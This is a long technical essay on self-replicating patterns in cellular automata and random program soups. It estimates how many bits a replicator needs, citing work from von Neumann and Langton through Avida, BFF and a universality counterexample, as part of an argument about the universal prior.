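However few bits it takes to specify a world's law and starting state, life can't evolve there unless something can copy itself. The fifth link in the premise, that such replicators are possible, has strong support because people have built them. The mathematician John von Neumann designed the first one in the 1940s, in a cellular automaton he devised for the purpose. Later designers simplified it, and some built replicators in Life, whose law takes only 18 bits to specify.

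### Von Neumann's machine

A machine that builds things from a blueprint can't reproduce simply by following a blueprint of itself. Its offspring needs a blueprint too, so the blueprint would have to contain a full copy of itself, and that copy another, without end. Von Neumann's solution was a machine with four parts: a constructor, a copier, a controller, and a tape that describes the other three parts but not itself. It reproduces in three steps:

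1. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the tape as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller in an empty part of the grid.
2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the tape symbol by symbol without carrying out any instructions.
3. The controller attaches the duplicate to the new machine and sets it going.

With a different tape, the constructor builds something else, so von Neumann's machine is a universal constructor as well as a replicator.

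*Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* (Langton, 1984) points out that living cells also use their genetic information in these two ways. Ribosomes follow genetic instructions to assemble proteins, while other enzymes copy the DNA regardless of what it codes for. Von Neumann worked out this logic before James Watson and Francis Crick discovered the structure of DNA in 1953.

The double use of the tape also makes heritable change possible. Suppose the tape describes a fifth part, D, which plays no role in reproduction, and the copier makes a mistake in the instructions for D. The offspring has a normal D, because the constructor read the original tape, but it carries the altered tape, so its descendants will all have the altered D. Damage to D itself is not inherited. A mistake in the instructions for the constructor or copier would usually end the line. Most changes break von Neumann's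 actual machine, so it shows how machines could evolve in principle but is unlikely to evolve itself.

### Smaller machines

Von Neumann died before finishing the design of his machine, which used a cellular automaton with 29 states. Arthur Burks completed the design and published it in 1966. The first complete working version, which Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published in 1995, used 32 states. It had 6,329 cells in its body and 145,315 on its tape, and took 63 billion steps to copy itself. By 2012 Goucher and William Buckley had reduced the total to 12,877 cells and the time to 180 million steps. cp4space's *Self-replication*, an earlier post on Goucher's blog, gives the tape's length as 8,920 three-valued digits, which hold about 14,000 bits. Goucher and Buckley shortened the tape by giving common instructions short codes. Reading these codes required a more complicated decoder,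 but the decoder added less space than the codes saved.

In 1968, E. F. Codd designed a universal constructor with only eight states, compared with von Neumann's 29. Tim Hutton first built it in 2010, with slight corrections. Using fewer states made the law simpler, but the machine was still enormous. Complex Projective 4-Space reports an estimate that it would take 1,000 years to replicate on a computer.

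Langton made the machine far smaller by giving up universal construction. His loop also has eight states, but it fits in a rectangle of 10 by 15 cells and copies itself in 151 steps. It replaces the tape with eight signals that circulate around a ring-shaped channel. Six of them each extend an arm by one cell, and the other two together turn it left. At a junction, every signal splits into two copies. One continues around the loop, and the other travels down the arm and takes effect at its tip. Each circuit builds one side and one corner, so four circuits complete a new square loop. Copies of the signals flow into the new loop, which then separates from its parent.

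Codd's signals were too long for a small self-copying loop, because extending the arm by one cell took a sequence six cells long. Langton changed the automaton's law so that a single signal could extend the arm, which moved some of the complexity from the pattern into the law. When a loop runs out of room to copy itself, it loses its signals and dies, so the colony grows like a coral reef, with living loops around a dead core.

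John Byl removed the loop's inner wall five years later, leaving 12 cells and six states. In 1993 Chou and Reggia removed the outer wall as well, which left six cells but brought the number of states back to eight. Byl's loop can't carry any other set of instructions, so it can't undergo heritable change. Some other loops can evolve to a limited extent.

*Zero-Cell/Zero-Residue* (Bayly, 2025) describes one of the newest designs, which takes the same approach much further. This 15-state constructor has a 12-cell tape and no permanent body, and it copies itself in 27 steps. It builds with temporary arms. A single instruction releases a moving cell that leaves a new tape behind it, so the machine needs no separate copier. The automaton's law includes Wireworld, a four-state automaton capable of universal computation, and the constructor can build Wireworld circuits. But it can't build arbitrary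 patterns from all 15 states, so it meets only a looser definition of universal construction.

The law is correspondingly large. A cell and its eight neighbours can form 15⁹ arrangements, about 38 billion, so a full table of the law would take about 1.5 × 10¹¹ bits. Bayly's rule file is much shorter because each line covers many arrangements. Bayly still concludes that the complexity lies in the law and the tape rather than in the body.

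### Copying that the law does by itself

Under some laws, copying takes no machinery. In Edward Fredkin's XOR rule, a cell is live at the next step if an odd number of cells in its neighbourhood are live now. In the version Langton describes, the neighbourhood is the cell and the four that share an edge with it. A single live cell becomes five separate ones at step 2, and there are five again at steps 4, 8, 16 and so on, each time twice as far apart. Because the rule depends only on whether the count is odd or even, each live cell in a larger pattern is copied as if the others were absent. A photograph 1,000 cells wide therefore becomes five copies after 1,024 steps. Any change to the photograph appears in all the copies, but natural selection can't favour one pattern over another because they all copy at the same rate.

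HighLife's law also takes 18 bits to specify, and it has a 12-cell replicator that fits in a 5×5 square. After 12 steps the replicator has become two, a short distance apart on a diagonal. When two neighbouring replicators would each produce a copy in the same place, the copies cancel. The number of replicators, counted every 12 steps, is therefore 1, 2, 2, 4, 2, 4, 4, 8 and then 2 again. The replicator has no tape or other part that could vary without stopping the copying.

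To exclude cases like Fredkin's, researchers often required a self-reproducing pattern to be a universal constructor. Langton thought this too strict, since no known organism is one and the first self-copying molecules almost certainly weren't. He proposed instead that the pattern should direct its own copying and use its stored information both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. Von Neumann's machine and Langton's loop meet this requirement, while the XOR and HighLife replicators don't.

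### Replicators in Life

John Conway showed in the 1970s that universal constructors are possible in Life, which does not follow from computational universality alone. He and his co-authors published only an outline of the idea, in 1982, and nobody has built his version. b3s23life's *New Wrinkles in the Slow-Salvo Construction Game* (2014) explains that a machine would fire fleets of gliders at a distant object, and the collisions would gradually turn the debris into a new machine.

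Later constructors mostly use slow salvos, which are streams of gliders travelling in the same direction, each arriving only after the debris from the previous collision has settled. Paul Chapman built a prototype in 2004 that could in theory make anything gliders can make, but he programmed it to build just one eater, a small pattern that absorbs gliders. The prototype could not copy its own tape.

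In 2010 Andrew Wade used this work to build Gemini, a pattern that moves by reconstructing itself. LifeWiki's *Gemini* lists it at 846,278 live cells in a box about 4.2 million cells on each side. Gliders carry the instructions back and forth between two identical machines. Each machine builds a replacement further along and deletes the machine that built it. After 33,699,586 steps the whole pattern has moved 5,120 cells in one direction and 1,024 in the other. The number of Geminis never increases, although Physics Today's *Gamer creates self-replicating mathematical organism* (2010) described the pattern as a replicator. Gemini was the widest moving pattern in Life until 2026, when Annelid overtook it.

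Dave Greene's 2013 replicator copies its tape as well as its machinery. Goucher doesn't count it as a replicator in the strictest sense, because each copy produces only a limited number of offspring and the number of copies able to reproduce never grows. He calls his own 0E0P metacell, completed in 2018, the first replicator in Life without that limit.

The 0E0P metacell is the Life pattern described earlier that imitates a single cell of another automaton. As LifeWiki's *Unit cell* explains, older metacells switched between an "on" and an "off" pattern, while this one destroys itself when it turns off and relies on its neighbours to build it again. The cycle runs as follows:

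1. The metacell receives a number from 1 to 7 from each of its four neighbours, or a 0 from an empty site.
2. It uses the four numbers to look up its new state in a table of 4,096 entries.
3. If the state is 0, it destroys itself without offspring. Otherwise it builds a new metacell in every vacant neighbouring site.
4. It sends its new state to all four neighbours and then destroys itself anyway.

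In Goucher's video, one metacell builds four and disappears. Those four build nine, including one at the original site, which is vacant again. The metacell at that site receives input from four neighbours, while the other eight receive input from only one or two. The table makes those eight self-destruct, so one metacell remains. With a table that applies Fredkin's rule, the metacells would keep multiplying.

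One cycle of the 0E0P metacell has 22 stages and takes about 2³⁶, or 69 billion, steps (Anivec 2024, *Shrinking The 0E0P Metacell*). Greene wrote in the same forum thread that the project took Goucher five years. Goucher expected the metacell's width to be the square root of its period, which would be about 262,000 cells, according to a forum post that gameoflifemaniac quotes in *Sample metapatterns made of Calcyman's metacells*. Pavel Grankovskiy has since built another replicator in Life, and its number of copies grows with the square of the time. Replicators on a plane can't sustain faster growth because the copies run out of room.

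Self-replicating machines are easy to build in Life in one respect, because unwanted debris can vanish. In the comments on a 2019 cp4space post, a reader described trying to build one in Critters, the reversible automaton that Cunningham suggested. The reader's device copied the signals in a circulating loop into a new stream, but it needed a steady supply of incoming gliders and produced waste. The reader saw no reason why it couldn't be extended to full self-replication, but didn't build a replicator.

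### Any pattern from 15 gliders

Life enthusiasts have also found a way to build any pattern that glider collisions can produce, however large, from just 15 gliders. biggieblog's *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* reports that they completed a 16-glider version in November 2022 and soon reduced the number to 15. Because the number of gliders is fixed, only the distances between them can specify which pattern to build, so the method stores the instructions in the length of one enormous gap.

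The gliders first collide to form four switch engines, patterns that travel diagonally and leave debris behind. One engine approaches the others from a distance D at a speed of one cell every 12 steps. A signal travels toward it at one cell every four steps, reaches it after 3D steps and takes another 3D steps to return. By then the engine has moved 6D/12 = D/2 cells, so the gap has halved. Whether the gap was odd or even gives one bit of the instructions, and the next round trip gives another. The bits control collisions that build the pattern and then clear away everything else.

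The demonstration pattern, a counter that displays decimal digits, required 1,665,791 bits. About 1.27 million of them build a more efficient construction arm, while the counter takes only 58,173. The gap's width would have to be a number with over 500,000 digits. No computer can simulate a gap that wide directly, so the demonstration supplies most of the bits another way.

Fifteen gliders have only 75 live cells, but a count of live cells is a poor measure of the information in a starting state. The distance between the gliders also has to be specified, and if its digits follow no simple pattern, specifying it takes about as many bits as the instructions themselves.

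### The cost of starting with a replicator

These constructions establish the fifth link for Life by showing that its 18-bit law permits replicators that carry heritable instructions. They don't show that replicators arise by themselves, because people designed every machine and placed it on a suitable grid, usually an empty one. A universe program could also include a replicator in its starting state, but the program would then be longer by the number of bits needed to describe the replicator.

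The table gives upper limits for five replicators, assuming the program writes out the law as a full table and the starting pattern cell by cell.

| Replicator | Law (bits) | Starting pattern (bits) | Directs its own copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighLife replicator | 18 | 25 | No |
| Langton's loop | 25,056 | 450 | Yes |
| Bayly's constructor | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 47 | Partly |
| Goucher and Buckley's machine | 167,772,160 | about 51,000 | Yes |
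| 0E0P metacell | 18 | about 69 billion | Yes |

Some of these limits are very loose. Langton lists only 219 of the law's 8,352 entries, because his loops never use the others. Specifying those takes about 3,500 bits, or roughly 4,000 with the loop itself. The metacell's box is mostly empty or regular, and Goucher designed it to run quickly in simulation, not to be as small as possible. But its lookup table alone can hold 12,288 bits, 192 times Xu's 64-bit allowance for a starting state that leads to intelligent life.

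Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* cites the HighLife replicator in support of that allowance. The replicator fits easily, but it is the only one of the five with both a small law and a small pattern, and it can't carry heritable instructions. No known replicator that directs its own copying in Life is close to 64 bits.

A program could search for the pattern instead of writing it out. It would try every finite starting pattern in Life, running each for longer and longer, until one turned into several separate copies of itself with nothing left over. The search is certain to succeed eventually, because the metacell can copy itself this way with the right table. Life's law and update loop probably fit in a few hundred bits, and the search might take a few hundred more. So some replicator in Life can probably be described in less than 1,000 bits, even if it has billions of cells. That is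 well above Xu's 64 bits but within his range of up to 8,000 for a whole universe. However, the search might first find a passive copier like HighLife's. A test that accepted only replicators capable of evolving would need more instructions, and nobody has written one.

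## Why universal computation does not guarantee replication

Universal computation does not guarantee replication, although a short argument seems to show that it does. Life is computationally universal, so it can run any program, including programs that simulate worlds with living things. By this argument, Life and every other universal law must contain living things, and the decades of work on building replicators in Life were unnecessary.

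This argument fails because a world that someone could set up to contain something won't necessarily contain it from a simple start. Suppose the shortest program for some living world takes 1,000 bits. To run that world inside Life, the starting state must include a computer made of Life patterns and a description of the living world for the computer to work on. The whole program can't be shorter than 1,000 bits, and will probably be much longer. Universality allows the description to be put in the starting state, but doesn't shorten it.

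The argument has a second flaw. In October 2025, Cotler and colleagues proved that a law can be universal without permitting any replicators, even if someone chooses the starting pattern.

### Hosting a computer and imitating a world

The proof depends on the difference between local and global universality. Local universality only requires room for a universal Turing machine in a finite patch of the grid, while global universality requires imitating every automaton of the same dimension across the whole grid. Local universality needs an encoder, a decoder and a third procedure, the delay function, which works out how many steps the automaton needs for the machine's next step. Outside the patch, the grid must hold a simple background made up of a finite number of regions that each repeat one block.

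For global universality, the encoder and decoder work on blocks of fixed size, and each simulated step takes a fixed number of real steps. Rule 76 simulates Rule 4 in this way, although neither is universal. Under Rule 4 a live cell survives only if both its neighbours are dead, while under Rule 76 one dead neighbour is enough. The encoder doubles every cell, so two adjacent live cells become four in a row. Rule 76 kills the middle two. The decoder outputs a live cell only when both cells in a pair are live, so it outputs two dead cells, as Rule 4 would.

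A reversible automaton can be locally universal but never globally universal. If one were globally universal, it could imitate an automaton that kills every cell in one step. Suppose the live cells start in a pattern that repeats across the grid. The encoded pattern also repeats, so it has only finitely many possible forms, and a reversible law must eventually return it to the first one. Decoding it would then give the original live cells, which should have stayed dead. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) also rules out global universality for reversible automata, and for linear ones such as Fredkin's XOR rule.

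### When the decoder does the computing

Local universality also requires the encoder, decoder and delay function to finish within a computable time limit that depends on how much tape is in use. Without this limit, almost anything would count as a computer. Cotler and colleagues give two examples:

- One automaton leaves its input untouched and adds a 1 to a tally at every step. The decoder counts the tally and runs a universal Turing machine on the input for that many steps.
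- Another automaton slides everything one cell to the left at each step. The encoder has already written out every stage of the computation in a row, and the decoder reads the stage that has reached the centre.

The decoded answers are correct in both cases, but the first automaton is only a clock and the second is only a conveyor belt.

Claims that a universe contains something can go wrong in the same way. If the read-out rule is unrestricted, a ticking clock "contains" a civilization, because the rule can simulate the civilization for one year per tick. The universal prior limits this by giving less weight to longer rules, although it doesn't penalize running time. A rule that simulates a civilization has to include the civilization's laws and starting state, so a program that also includes the clock is longer than one that simulates the civilization directly. The 16 bits Xu allows for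 reading out could specify almost nothing of a hidden world like this.

Even with a fair encoder and decoder, universality can be defined in different ways, and Theyssier (2021), in *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata*, warns against expecting the same consequences from each. In one of his examples, each cell can only move down an ordered list of states. This automaton can carry out computations of unlimited length, but it can't do so efficiently if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true. A cell with n states can change at most n − 1 times, so nothing can stay active in one place forever.

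Another of Theyssier's examples computes efficiently inside finite zones, but a zone loses a cell whenever the moving head reaches its edge, so all activity eventually stops. He also distinguishes logic gates that work once from gates that reset themselves. A living thing needs parts that work repeatedly, so a universality proof based on single-use gates is poor evidence that a law could support life.

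### A minimum requirement for replicators

There is no agreed definition of non-trivial self-replication, so Cotler and colleagues state a condition that any automaton with universal self-replicators must meet. The automaton must have a finite pattern that passes through at least two different forms, and the number of copies of that pattern must grow without limit. Copies may be rotated, reflected or at a different stage of the sequence of forms. The starting state must have a simple background outside some finite region, and the number of copies must be finite each time one counts them. Otherwise, a background that already contained endless copies would qualify.

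Requiring two forms excludes a single live cell that merely spreads, but the condition is easy to meet. Langton's loop meets it, and so does a glider gun, a Life pattern that can emit a new glider every 30 steps, even though gliders don't copy themselves. An automaton that fails the condition can't support even a gun.

### The non-talking heads automaton

Cotler and colleagues then built a one-dimensional automaton that is locally universal but fails the condition. Each cell holds a tape symbol and may also hold a head, which works like the reading and writing part of a Turing machine. Cells can carry arrows too. The automaton works as follows:

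1. Each head follows the instructions of the same universal Turing machine. It reads the symbol in its cell, writes a new one, changes its internal state, and moves or stays put.
2. When a head leaves a cell, it marks the cell with an arrow in the direction it went.
3. If two heads are next to each other, both halt permanently.
4. If a head is about to enter a cell whose arrow points away from it, it halts instead.

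If there is only one head and the tape has no arrows at the start, the automaton is a universal Turing machine. The arrows never stop a lone head, because each one points in the direction the head left and so points at the head when it comes back. An arrow that points away from an approaching head must come from another head or from the starting state.

These rules trap every head between the starting positions of its two neighbours. Suppose three heads start at cells 0, 10 and 25. The middle head can't reach cell 0, for one of three reasons:

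- If the left head is still there, both halt when they become neighbours.
- If the left head has moved left, it has left an arrow at cell 0 that points away from the middle head.
- If the left head has moved right, the two heads meet before the middle one gets to cell 0.

The same reasoning applies on the right, so the middle head stays between cells 1 and 24 forever.

The automaton never creates new heads, and a cell changes only when a head is in it or moves into it. Finitely many heads can keep only a limited number of patterns active at once. If the background contains an endless row of heads, each is trapped, so a disturbance in the middle can affect only the nearest ones. The rest of the background keeps repeating, so any pattern there has infinitely many copies, which the condition excludes. The middle is finite and can hold only a limited number of copies. No pattern can multiply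 without limit in either case.

A universal computer may be unable to reproduce even though it can run a quine, a program that prints its own text. A quine copies only a description. In this automaton, a head can copy a stretch of tape, but it can't make another head to read the copy. Cotler and colleagues compare the automaton to a biological system that can use its DNA to make proteins but can't reproduce.

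### Where Life and Rule 110 fall

Every globally universal automaton supports universal self-replicators, which are replicators that can also carry out any computation. Every automaton that supports universal self-replicators is locally universal. However, some locally universal automata do not support universal self-replicators, and some automata that support them are not globally universal.

| Automaton | Locally universal | Supports universal self-replicators | Globally universal |
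|---|---|---|---|
| Non-talking heads | Yes | No | No |
| Rule 110 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reversible imitation of von Neumann's automaton | Yes | Yes | No |
| Life | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A globally universal cellular automaton can support replicators because it can simulate von Neumann's automaton, including his self-replicating machine. The simulated machine is larger and slower by fixed factors. Cotler and colleagues don't have a full definition of replication, so they assume that this kind of simulation preserves it, which seems reasonable.

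To make a one-dimensional replicator, they changed von Neumann's machine so that its arm builds each copy level with the parent, which keeps all the activity within a strip 2,000 cells high. Each column of the strip then becomes one cell with 29²⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 9,700 bits. A one-dimensional automaton can therefore support universal replicators, though this one is far from simple.

Cotler and colleagues credit Bruno Durand and Zsuzsanna Róka with showing in 1999 that Life is globally universal. The hierarchy therefore implies that replicators exist in Life, as people have also shown by building them.

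Rule 110 is a harder case because its known computer depends on an endless background. Gliders from the right carry the program, which is the cyclic tag system's list of words, and gliders from the left turn moving data into fixed tape symbols. A copy of the computer would need its own supply of both. Cotler and colleagues still conjecture that Rule 110 supports universal self-replicators, and suspect a modest extension of the existing construction might be enough. A proof that Rule 110 is globally universal would settle the question, but would probably require a very different encoding.

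### How far this weakens the premise

The non-talking heads automaton is a counterexample to the general inference from universality to replication, and its law doesn't need an especially long description. It could use Neary and Woods's 15-state universal machine, whose instructions take about 180 bits. With a halting state added, each cell would have 136 possible states, and a full table of the law would take about 18 million bits. But the table follows from the machine's instructions and the few rules about arrows and collisions, so a few hundred bits could be enough to specify the law.

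A random start would also fail in this automaton. If all 136 states were equally likely, 16 out of 17 cells would contain a head. A head would avoid halting immediately only if neither neighbouring cell contained one, which has a 1 in 289 chance, and the few heads that didn't halt would be trapped. So a universal law can still produce almost nothing from an ordinary start.

The theorem concerns replicators in the automaton's own physics, while Christiano's premise also allows for replicators in a world that the automaton simulates. A single head could compute the history of a Life grid on its tape, including a 0E0P metacell that multiplies. Cotler and colleagues wouldn't count those copies, because only the cells around the head are active at any moment. They describe a similar problem when a reversible one-dimensional automaton simulates an irreversible one. In the known methods, each simulated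 step takes longer as more cells become occupied, so the simulated organisms slow down as they multiply.

The universal prior doesn't penalize slow programs, and a Turing machine that runs a universe program is itself a head moving along a tape. An automaton that fails the replication condition could therefore still simulate a world with evolved agents in it, provided its starting state included a description of that world.

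The theorem also doesn't show how often simple universal laws lack replicators, since this automaton was designed to lack them. Boyer and Theyssier proved that in certain families, almost all rules with large enough tables are globally universal. By the hierarchy, almost all of those rules also support replicators, so universal laws without replicators are probably rare in these families. They had neither a result nor an intuition for one-dimensional automata in general.

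Cotler and colleagues think it plausible that only a small or vanishing share of automata are locally universal as the number of states grows and the neighbourhood stays fixed. They suspect that non-trivial replication is a weaker requirement and may be more common. Langton's loop shows that replicators don't have to be universal computers, so a survey of only universal laws could miss many laws that permit replication.

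Even a law that permits replicators may not produce them from an ordinary start. Cotler and colleagues conjecture that on any large enough Life grid whose opposite edges join up, at least a positive fraction δ of starting states leads to non-trivial replication. As they word it, δ can depend on the size of the grid. A grid of A cells has 2^A starting states, so a single one containing a designed replicator would be enough to satisfy the conjecture for that grid. A conjecture that replicators arise easily would need one positive δ that holds for every large enough grid.

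## Whether replicators arise without a designer

In *Winning Ways*, the 1982 book that outlines his universal constructor, Conway and his co-authors Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy wrote that a large enough random Life grid would probably, after a long time, produce intelligent, self-reproducing animals. They relied on chance, since an infinite random grid contains every finite pattern somewhere. If they were right, an 18-bit law and a supply of random bits would be enough for the sixth link in the premise, that replicators arise from a start nobody arranged to produce them.

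### The size of field that chance requires

A random Life field soon settles into ash, the small patterns that stay still or repeat, with about 3% of cells live. Enthusiasts have run trillions of 16×16 random starts and catalogued what was left, without finding a replicator. This isn't surprising, because a trillion starts should include a particular pattern only if it has no more than about 48 cells. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, and a pattern can sit in at most 256 (2⁸) places in each square.

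The calculation that gave patterns of about 398 cells for a field of 10¹²⁰ cells also gives the field size needed to contain a known replicator. The table assumes that each replicator is in its own automaton and that all cell states are equally likely.

| Replicator | Bits in the pattern | Cells in a field with about one copy |
|---|---|---|
| HighLife replicator | 25 | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Langton's loop | 450 | 3 × 10¹³⁵ |
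| 0E0P metacell (Life) | about 69 billion | 1 followed by about 21 billion zeros |

The HighLife replicator should turn up in a square less than 6,000 cells wide, though neighbouring patterns would usually destroy it. The figure for the metacell is probably far too high, because it is based on getting every cell of one particular machine right, when any other replicator would do and many starting patterns could develop into one. But a replicator that took only 12,288 bits to specify, the size of the metacell's lookup table, would still need a field of about 10³⁶⁹⁹ cells.

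Such numbers are no obstacle to a universe program, but a pointer to the replicator would take about as many bits as the pattern itself, as with a Boltzmann brain. But a replicator, unlike a Boltzmann brain, can spread. If its descendants eventually filled most of the plane, a short pointer could be enough, because almost any place at a late enough time would contain some of them, and very large times can have very short descriptions. If ash confined them to the rare spots where they began, the pointer would be as long as before.

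### Spreading through ash

Flint's question about taking control of a random region raises the same difficulty. He imagined a grid 10³⁰ cells on each side, filled at random except for a corner square 10²⁰ cells wide, which a designer can fill freely. The designer must make the whole grid resemble a giant smiling face after 10⁶⁰ steps. Because the random part might contain a rival machine, Flint asked only for a design that works for at least 99% of random fillings. Drawing a face is harder than surviving, but both require a machine that can get through ash.

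Most machines in the Game of Life can't recover from damage. Cunningham said that changing almost anything in a typical pattern makes it explode and leave more debris behind. A block, the 2×2 square of live cells, recovers if it loses any one cell but not if a live cell appears next to it. He described it as an open problem whether any pattern can recover from a change to any single cell. A machine also has little warning of danger. Gliders move diagonally into empty space as fast as any pattern can, so no signal can travel ahead of an approaching glider.

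Cunningham slowly fired gliders at a field of ash along 20 adjacent lanes. He hoped each collision would destroy more ash than it created, cutting a path 20 cells wide. Instead, the collisions created more ash than they destroyed, and the ash grew back towards the source like a stalagmite. Another commenter had got the same result with glider guns.

Life hobbyists later found more promising methods. Dave Greene, who built the 2013 replicator, reported on experiments from October 2021. He wrote that nobody had fully proved random ash could be cleared, but that a workable mechanism looked much more likely than a year earlier. He thought such a mechanism might let a very slow builder of smiling faces succeed more than 99% of the time.

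Cunningham proposed using these methods in a replicator that clears the ash around it and builds copies of itself in the cleared space. Each copy would leave walls of ash between itself and its offspring, so if one exploded, the others would survive and could replace it. Such a population could withstand many failures. If each copy attempted four offspring, the population would tend to grow as long as more than a quarter of the attempts succeeded and there was still ash to clear. Nobody has built this machine. It would need equipment for clearing ash as well as for copying itself, so it would probably be rarer in a random field than a replicator that works only in empty space.

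A sparser start would give replicators more room. According to William Poundstone's book *The Recursive Universe*, Conway expected life to emerge in fields of very low density, with perhaps one live cell in a billion. At that density, most live cells are alone and die on the first step. The simplest lasting patterns need three live cells close together, which happens roughly once in 10²⁶ cells. A new replicator would therefore typically have an empty region about 10¹³ cells wide around it.

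The replicator itself would be much rarer, because each live cell it needs reduces its chance by a factor of a billion, or 30 bits. The space also wouldn't stay empty, because some ten-cell patterns grow forever by leaving trails of debris, and a particular ten-cell pattern turns up about once in 10⁹⁰ cells. These growing patterns would be far apart but would vastly outnumber replicators with hundreds or thousands of live cells. A replicator's descendants would have a long time to multiply, but would eventually run into debris.

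### Replicators in other automata

Replicators may arise more easily under other laws than under Life's. In *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, Yin (2026) ran all 262,144 Life-like rules from random starts on a 64×64 grid for 256 steps. Yin used a loose test for multiplying patterns, which a rule passed if the number of separate clusters kept rising or the same cluster appeared at least three times. Of the rules tested, 20,152 (7.69%) passed. Life was one of them, presumably because the debris left after a run contains many identical blocks and blinkers.

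In the strictest test, Yin places one cluster on an empty grid, checks that it copies itself, and then deletes single cells from it. A rule passes only if at least half of the deletions prevent copying, which shows that the copying depends on the pattern's structure. Yin estimates that 1.56% of Life-like rules would pass, or about 1 in 64 (6 bits).

That estimate depends heavily on how long the simulations run. When Yin ran the loose test for twice as many steps, about two-thirds of a sample of rules that had failed it passed. The strictest test may also exclude good replicators, since 58% of the rules that reached it had patterns that copied themselves even after losing a cell. None of the tests checks whether a pattern's copies inherit changes to it, which evolution requires.

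Replicators can also arise in two-state automata outside the Life-like family. If a rule depends on how the live neighbours are arranged, but treats rotated arrangements alike, its table has 140 one-bit entries. *Self-Replicating Hierarchical Structures Emerge in a Binary Cellular Automaton* (Yang, 2023) describes such a rule, called Outlier. Small clusters form from a random start, and some of them duplicate themselves. If the start is sparse enough, the clusters gather into larger formations that also replicate.

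Yang found Outlier through a long automated search for rules that allow open-ended evolution, so most rules in its family are probably less productive. But the rule takes at most 140 bits to specify, regardless of how it was found. Adding a grid and an update loop, as for Life, would bring the program to a few hundred bits. Random input bits would set the starting state, so nobody needs to include a replicator.

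Chou and Reggia reported in 1997 that self-replicating structures could emerge from random starting conditions in an automaton. Yang notes that earlier automata with emergent replicators had sets of states designed for the purpose. In such cases the automaton's law already contains part of what the replicator needs, which makes the program longer and so lowers its weight under the universal prior.

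### Random programs that copy themselves

Computer programs provide better measurements, because researchers can generate them at random and test each one. Avida is a software system in which short programs reproduce, mutate and compete for space. Avida experiments usually begin with a handwritten replicator, because researchers assumed that chance would never produce one.

*Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption by running every possible eight-instruction program in Avida. Avida has 26 instructions, so there are 26⁸ such programs, or about 209 billion. Of these, 914 could replicate, which is one in 228 million, or about 28 bits of information. No seven-instruction program could replicate.

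All 914 replicators contain the same three instructions. One allocates memory for an offspring, another copies an instruction into it, and the third splits the offspring off as a separate program. Each of these steps takes a single symbol in Avida, whereas a replicator in Life has to carry them out with gliders and collisions. Adami and LaBar (2015) point out in *From Entropy to Information* that replicators would be very easy to find if one symbol meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in". The rarity of replicators therefore depends on what the instructions do as well as how many a program needs.

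Adami and LaBar also tested longer programs. The standard hand-written replicator had 15 instructions, and the chance of producing that program at random is 26⁻¹⁵, or about 71 bits. Among a billion random programs of the same length, they found 58 replicators, so the chance of producing any replicator is about 2⁻²⁴, or 24 bits. An estimate based only on the hand-written program would have made replicators seem about 10¹⁴ times rarer than they are. Estimates based on the known replicators in Life could be just as misleading, though nobody has a way to measure by how much.

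Replicators were even more common among programs of 30 instructions, at 106 per billion, because the few instructions that matter could appear in more places. At 100 instructions the rate fell to about 57 per billion. Adami and LaBar suggest it fell because a longer program is more likely to contain an instruction that spoils the copying.

Replicators can arise much more often when some ingredients are more common than others. The researchers counted how often each instruction appeared in the 58 replicators and generated another billion programs with those frequencies. They found 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many, which saves 8 bits. They compare this to natural environments that supply more of some chemical building blocks than others. A universe program would need extra bits to state the frequencies, unless its law produced a suitable bias without extra instructions.

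Other computer worlds have produced replicators. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) recounts that A. N. Pargellis measured in 1996 how likely replicators were to arise in a system later known as Amoeba. They appeared either among the random starting programs or through mutations of programs that copied themselves imperfectly. Cotler and colleagues mention that John Koza found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search.

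In Coreworld, where programs share one memory, replicators of only two instructions often took over. When its creators added a more complex replicator that they knew could copy itself, copying errors eventually drove it extinct. So a replicator can be too fragile to last even in a world that allows copying.

### Soups of interacting programs

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether replicators could arise among programs that merely run and overwrite one another. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte programs in BFF, a version of brainfuck. BFF has ten instructions and ignores any byte that isn't one of them. Two instructions copy a byte from one place in memory to another.

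The soup works as follows:

1. The computer picks two programs at random and joins them end to end.
2. It runs the 128 bytes as one program, which can change any part of itself.
3. It cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup.

Nothing in these rules rewards copying. But if a program happens to overwrite its partner with a copy of itself, there are then two copies, and both can do the same to other programs. In 1,000 runs with a low rate of random mutation, replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds about 40% of the time. They did so about as often without mutation.

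To test whether the replicators had been present from the start, the researchers stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds. Replicators had taken over only three of them. When the researchers added one hand-written replicator at the start, replicators took over 22% of runs. They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, rather than because of lucky starting programs or mutations.

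Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, dispute that explanation, although their team includes some of the same researchers. The 2024 experiments detected replicators only once they had taken over. Knierim and colleagues wrote a test that runs a single program with random partners through five generations and checks whether most of its bytes survive. This let them measure when the first replicator appeared, whether or not it spread.

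Finding a replicator in the soup took 5 million programs on average. Generating random programs without the soup took 29 million. Interaction therefore makes the search only about six times faster, a saving of less than 3 bits. Changing the frequencies of the bytes helped more than the soup did. When half the bytes were drawn from the instructions and the number 64, which helps to line up a program with its partner, one program in 94,000 was a replicator.

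The table puts these results beside those from Avida.

| Random programs | Programs per replicator | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Avida, 8 instructions | 228 million | 27.8 |
| Avida, 15 instructions | 17 million | 24.0 |
| Avida, 30 instructions | 9.4 million | 23.2 |
| BFF, all bytes equally likely | 29 million | 24.8 |
| BFF, tuned frequencies | 94,000 | 16.5 |

Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators must develop from smaller pieces that programs have copied and combined. Limiting how many such combinations could build on each other delayed the first replicators only slightly, but it stopped them from taking over the soup. So the dispute is mainly about how the first replicator appears, since without interaction it would have nothing to overwrite and couldn't spread.

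### Languages without easy copying

All these languages make copying easy, and some make it extremely easy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of the language Forth in which one instruction copies a byte to the same position in the partner program. A single byte is then a replicator of sorts, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds.

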